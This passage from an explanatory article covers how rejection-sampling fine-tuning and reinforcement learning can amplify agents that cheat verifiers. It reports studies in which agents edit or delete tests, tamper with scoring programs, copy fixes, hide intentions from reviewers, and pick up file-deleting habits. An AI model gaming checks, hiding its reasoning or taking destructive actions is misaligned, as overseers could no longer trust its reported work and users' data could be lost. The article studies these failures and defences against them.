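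If a model starts with no successes, fresh sampling may not help either. Llama-3.2-1B scored zero on Countdown before training and still scored zero after GRPO, after training on successes, and after training on successes and failures together.

### RFT between two stages of reinforcement learning

Developers can combine RFT with reinforcement learning. Tencent trained *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, a 2026 model for robots and other physical agents, with RFT between two stages of GRPO, following a pattern from DeepSeek-R1.

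After the first stage, the GRPO-trained model makes four attempts at each question in a much broader collection than the one used for reinforcement learning. Attempts are discarded if the answer fails the verifier or if a second model judges the reasoning incoherent or repetitive. The selection also favours questions on which the attempts agree, to exclude lucky guesses. This leaves about a million examples, but probably over-represents questions the model already answers reliably. The developers add ordinary question-and-answer data and, as in ReST-EM, restart training from the original model, because the GRPO-trained model's outputs have become narrow.

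In the second stage, two copies of the new model train separately with GRPO. One trains on tasks with graded rewards, such as pointing to an object, where short, precise answers work best. The other trains on tasks with right-or-wrong rewards, such as choosing the next step of a plan, where longer reasoning helps. The developers then merge the two copies into one model, which averages 65.6 over 38 benchmarks, against 61.2 for the strongest competitor of similar size. That comparison covers the entire pipeline, so it does not isolate the RFT stage's contribution.

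## What a success filter selects besides success

A success filter keeps every attempt that passes the verifier's check, including false positives, where the reasoning or conduct is wrong. In mathematics, these are right answers reached by wrong reasoning, such as the solutions with spurious steps that Setlur and colleagues studied. In software, an agent can pass the tests by editing them or by copying the official fix. Accepted attempts also contain habits that accompany success without causing it. As *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out, every response that developers keep becomes a training target, so the process that produced it must also be worth imitating.

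### How the share of cheating can grow

Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, of which 20 are sound, 10 cheat and 70 fail. The check accepts all the sound attempts and all the cheats, so a third of the RFT training set consists of cheats. A model that reproduced this set exactly would cheat in 33% of its attempts instead of 10%. Its pass rate would rise from 30% to 100%, which would look like a complete success.

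If training reproduced the mix of accepted attempts exactly, the ratio of one cheat to two sound attempts would stay the same in later rounds. The ratio rises if cheating is easier to repeat. Deleting a failing test works much the same way in any project, while a sound repair has to fit the particular bug. If each round doubled the ratio of cheats to sound attempts, the cheats' share of accepted attempts would go from 33% to 50%, 67% and then 80%.

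Repetition can also increase the share of cheats within a single task. Suppose a model has 20 sound solutions, each with a probability of 1%, and one cheating trick with a probability of 10%. If every possible attempt has its own logit, the policy gradient raises the trick's logit ten times as fast as each sound solution's. One update with a step size of 10 would raise the cheats' share of accepted attempts from 33% to 48%.

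Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a general condition for reinforcement learning with a fixed, imperfect verifier. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probability of producing a sound attempt, a cheat and a rejected attempt. The cheats' share $q$ of accepted attempts grows when

$$(s_H - s_G)^{\top}(s_G - s_N) + q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favour sound attempts over failures favour cheats even more. The second term is never negative. For given gradients it grows with $q$, so cheating can reinforce itself. The first RFT update on pooled successes follows the same gradient, so the condition also applies to that update, but not to later passes over stored samples.

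Cheats probably make up a larger share of the successes on hard tasks, where sound successes are rare. If an agent has a 2% chance of solving a task soundly and a 2% chance of passing it by cheating, half of its accepted attempts are cheats. Sampling each task until it has a set number of successes reduces RFT's bias towards easy tasks, but it would also add more of these cheats to the training data.

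### How common false positives are

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) found faulty reasoning behind 4 of 29 right answers (14%) from OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking and 12 of 25 (48%) from its o4-mini. These rates are probably well above normal, because the test used 32 questions on which a baseline model had reached the right answer only through faulty reasoning.

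Software tests also accept many wrong solutions. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). In one task, the code had to convert a password to text before sending it to another program. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Some of the new tests may reject valid repairs, although the method includes a step to loosen tests that are too strict.

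According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers would decline to merge roughly half of the agents' test-passing patches. Unlike human programmers, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

These figures don't separate honest mistakes from cheating. For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team ran an automated review of the shortcuts that one of its models took on software training tasks. The model passed 60.0% of the time overall. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

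| Behaviour | Share of all attempts | Pass rate | Share of passing attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | 25.8% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% | 19.9% |
| Tampering with the scoring program | 8.3% | 41.5% | 5.7% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% | 7.2% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% | 5.2% |

A success filter would make retrieved solutions more common in the training data, because they pass more often than other attempts. It would make overfitting somewhat rarer, but a quarter of the accepted attempts would still overfit. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories, which is probably why searching those histories no longer helped.

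### A few cheats in the training data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harm a few cheats can do. The model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target in one file, and a second file tests the expression. The model can edit both files. To build a training set, the team collected about 16,000 attempts from o4-mini, which sometimes rewrote the test when it could not find a solution. They kept the 15,599 that passed, of which about 1.2%, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

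Models fine-tuned on this set hardly cheated at first. The team then trained them with GRPO, using the same test as the reward. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of problems, but it did not learn to cheat when GRPO started from the original model. When the team removed the cheats before fine-tuning and repeated the run, cheating stayed near zero and the model properly solved about 78% of the problems, the best result of any version.

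Llama-3.1-8B did not start cheating even after training on the cheats. Three smaller models did, and they started sooner when cheats made up 10% or 20% of a fixed set of 2,000 examples than when they made up 5%. The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's passing solutions that a monitor judged to be cheats rose from 3% before any training to 38% after GRPO. The training data came from a stronger model and GRPO amplified the cheating, so the experiment does not show that repeated RFT would have the same effect.

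### Unwanted habits in well-behaved data

Removing every cheat from the training data may not stop a model from learning to cheat. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. Azarbal used a system prompt to instruct the model to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, which means writing code that just returns the expected answer for a particular test. The model special-cased 28% of the time. Azarbal sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones, removed any remaining cheats, and checked the data by hand, which left 146 honest solutions.

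Azarbal then fine-tuned the model on these solutions without the prompt that had encouraged cheating. The model cheated more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When the training examples kept the original prompt, cheating fell. The reasoning in the honest solutions probably explains part of this difference, since the model had mentioned the test cases in half of that reasoning and had written that it intended to pass them in 32%. Training without the prompt taught the model to think about the tests unasked. Azarbal did not train on the code alone, which would have shown how much the reasoning mattered.

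The same data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. For those two models, the honest outcomes seem to have mattered more than the suspicious reasoning. The experiment is relevant to self-training because some methods also change the prompt between sampling and training, such as STaR, which removes the hint that helped the model reach the answer.

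Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, observed a related effect over many rounds. They had a model respond to 20 harmful requests with the word "Excellent" added as a cue, then trained it to give the same responses without the cue. Qwen3 14B initially gave safe responses to all 20, but its compliance on a separate set of harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%. Randomly generated harmless requests did not produce the effect, but harmless requests chosen by a search did. The method matches the model's token probabilities and has no success filter, so the result is only indirect evidence about RFT.

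Data can also pass on a trait that it never mentions. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. In their experiment, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a teacher model told to love cats continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes everything except the numbers, and a student fine-tuned on them sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect mainly when teacher and student shared a base model.

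Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the model's weights, and it depended on the rank of the LoRA update, which sets how many weights training adds. When the preference was for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers at rank 32, but in 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% for the untrained Qwen model. Even at rank 32, the figure fell to 12.9% when they tested the student without the system prompt it had seen in training.

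In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for harmless tasks. They discarded every plan that contained any of 25 deletion-related patterns and trained students on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, students with the same 8-billion-parameter base model chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. The three training runs ranged from 8.8% to 59.8%.

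Some of that increase came from the short format of the plans, which taught students to act before investigating. A control student, trained on plans in the same format from an unbiased teacher, reached 6.9%. In a test where agents could investigate first and their actions took effect, the biased teacher's students destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 11.2% for the control and 6.4% for the untrained model. The tendency did not transfer when the teacher deleted things only after a trigger phrase, and the students mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to delete. Dang and colleagues used LoRA at rank 16, so the effect might not occur with full fine-tuning.

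Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, removed the harmful steps from about 1,000 synthetic agent trajectories and kept the rest. In a test scenario, Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information in 4.6% of runs before training, 24.9% after training on the unfiltered trajectories and 24.6% after training on the filtered ones. Training on trajectories that were harmless from the start still raised the rate to 15.5%, so part of the increase came from fine-tuning on this kind of data even without harmful examples. The scenario used a single prompt, and separate tests for scheming found none.

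Filtering worked in *Countdown-Code* but not in these two agent experiments, probably because of how the data was generated. The model in *Countdown-Code* cheated only occasionally, so removing the cheats left ordinary solutions. Dang and colleagues' teacher had the unwanted tendency throughout, and Dixit's generator was instructed to produce harmful actions, so the tendency could affect every trajectory. In ordinary self-training, the teacher and student start as the same model, but they can diverge. ReST-EM samples from the latest policy but restarts training from the original base model, which might not remove a habit that the policy picked up in an earlier round. None of these experiments tested that.

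### Mislabelled preference pairs

With DPO, a false positive becomes the preferred trajectory. In the example with 100 attempts, pairing every accepted attempt with every rejected one gives 2,100 pairs, and the preferred attempt is a cheat in 700 of them. These pairs push the model towards the cheat and away from an honest failure, which may contain many good steps.

The damage is greater if the verifier also rejects sound work. Suppose it rejects 5 of the 20 sound attempts. RFT would lose those examples, but DPO would have 50 pairs that prefer a cheat to a sound attempt. Each pair would push the model towards the cheat and away from the behaviour the developers want. DPO also gives extra weight to pairs that the model ranks against the label, so if the model favours the sound attempt by 2 in implicit reward in each pair, one wrongly labelled pair gets about as much weight as seven correctly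 labelled ones.

There is little direct evidence on how such labels affect agents. In Di and colleagues' mathematics experiment, accuracy fell sharply when some of the rejected solutions could be right. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that wrong preference labels made a learned reward model easier to exploit, but it did not study DPO.

DPO has an advantage over RFT once developers can identify cheats. RFT can only remove a cheat from the training data, whereas DPO can use it as the rejected example in a pair with a sound attempt. Khalifa and colleagues tested a similar idea in GRPO by giving detected cheats a lower reward. Cheating fell below 20%, and the model kept getting better at solving the problems properly.

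### Stronger checks

The simplest defence is to make cheating impossible. While generating demonstrations for *SWE-Lego* (2026), Tao, Chen and colleagues noticed that their agent sometimes looked up the fix in the project's later history. After they removed that history, the share of attempts that produced a usable trajectory fell only from 31% to 30%. Agents may still find other ways to cheat. In *Maco-RL* (2026), one copied the missing code from a leftover build folder. The researchers then deleted such copies and restored the original test files before scoring.

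Better tests catch honest mistakes as well as cheating. For web pages, the Qwen team built a judge that operates each page in a browser, and used it to select the best of four attempts for RFT. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The team did not run RFT with a weaker judge for comparison, but in reinforcement learning with judges given only code and screenshots, the model wrote ever longer code to raise the score it got from them.

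Stronger checks may barely improve benchmark scores. Tao and colleagues removed about 500 low-quality successes, including some that had modified the tests, from 14,600 trajectories. The trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40.4% to 41.0%, or three more tasks out of 500. The *Countdown-Code* results suggest that the larger benefit might appear only in later reinforcement learning.

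### Reviewing the reasoning

A reviewer who reads the whole attempt can catch cheats that a test of the final result misses, but automatic reviewers make many errors. In *FrogNano* (2026), simple rules flagged 546 of 2,499 software trajectories as possible cheating, and a language model confirmed only 31 of them. Deleting everything flagged would have thrown away the other 515. Azarbal's judge missed two or three cheats that a person then found.

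Review also fails when no single attempt looks wrong. Dang and colleagues had a language model check their filtered plans for any hint of deletion. It removed 1 of 1,200 plans, and the students remained as destructive as before. Selecting for innocent-looking reasoning over many rounds also risks teaching a model to hide its intentions. Khalifa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model under strong training pressure learned to do this while it continued to cheat.

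### Inspecting the data between rounds

Moya and colleagues proved that the verifier's own records are not enough to detect these errors. If training records only tasks, attempts and verdicts, the record looks the same whether every accepted attempt is sound or some are cheats. More samples and rounds therefore do not help, and detecting the errors requires outside knowledge of what counts as correct.

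A fairly small audit can show that some accepted attempts are cheats. If 1.2% of them are, a random sample of 250 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Removing all the cheats is harder, because it requires searching the whole set for the pattern found in the audit.

Inspection has to continue because the cheating changes. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes many new forms of cheating that appeared only in the later stages of reinforcement learning. The strongest evidence for regular inspection comes from an experiment in which the Qwen team used a monitor to penalise known shortcuts during reinforcement learning. After each training interval, a reviewing agent examined new trajectories, and the team added any recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list.

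| Average over three versions of SWE-bench | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate was lower with the monitor, so developers who looked only at the tests would have chosen the worse model. The same monitor produced these scores, so they could leave out any shortcuts it failed to detect. The method should also work for RFT if developers delete the flagged attempts before each round, but the team tested it only in reinforcement learning.

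Finally, developers can test the newly trained agent itself on tasks that would reveal a bad habit, as Dang and colleagues recommend. Their destructive students scored about as well as the untrained model on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the change.
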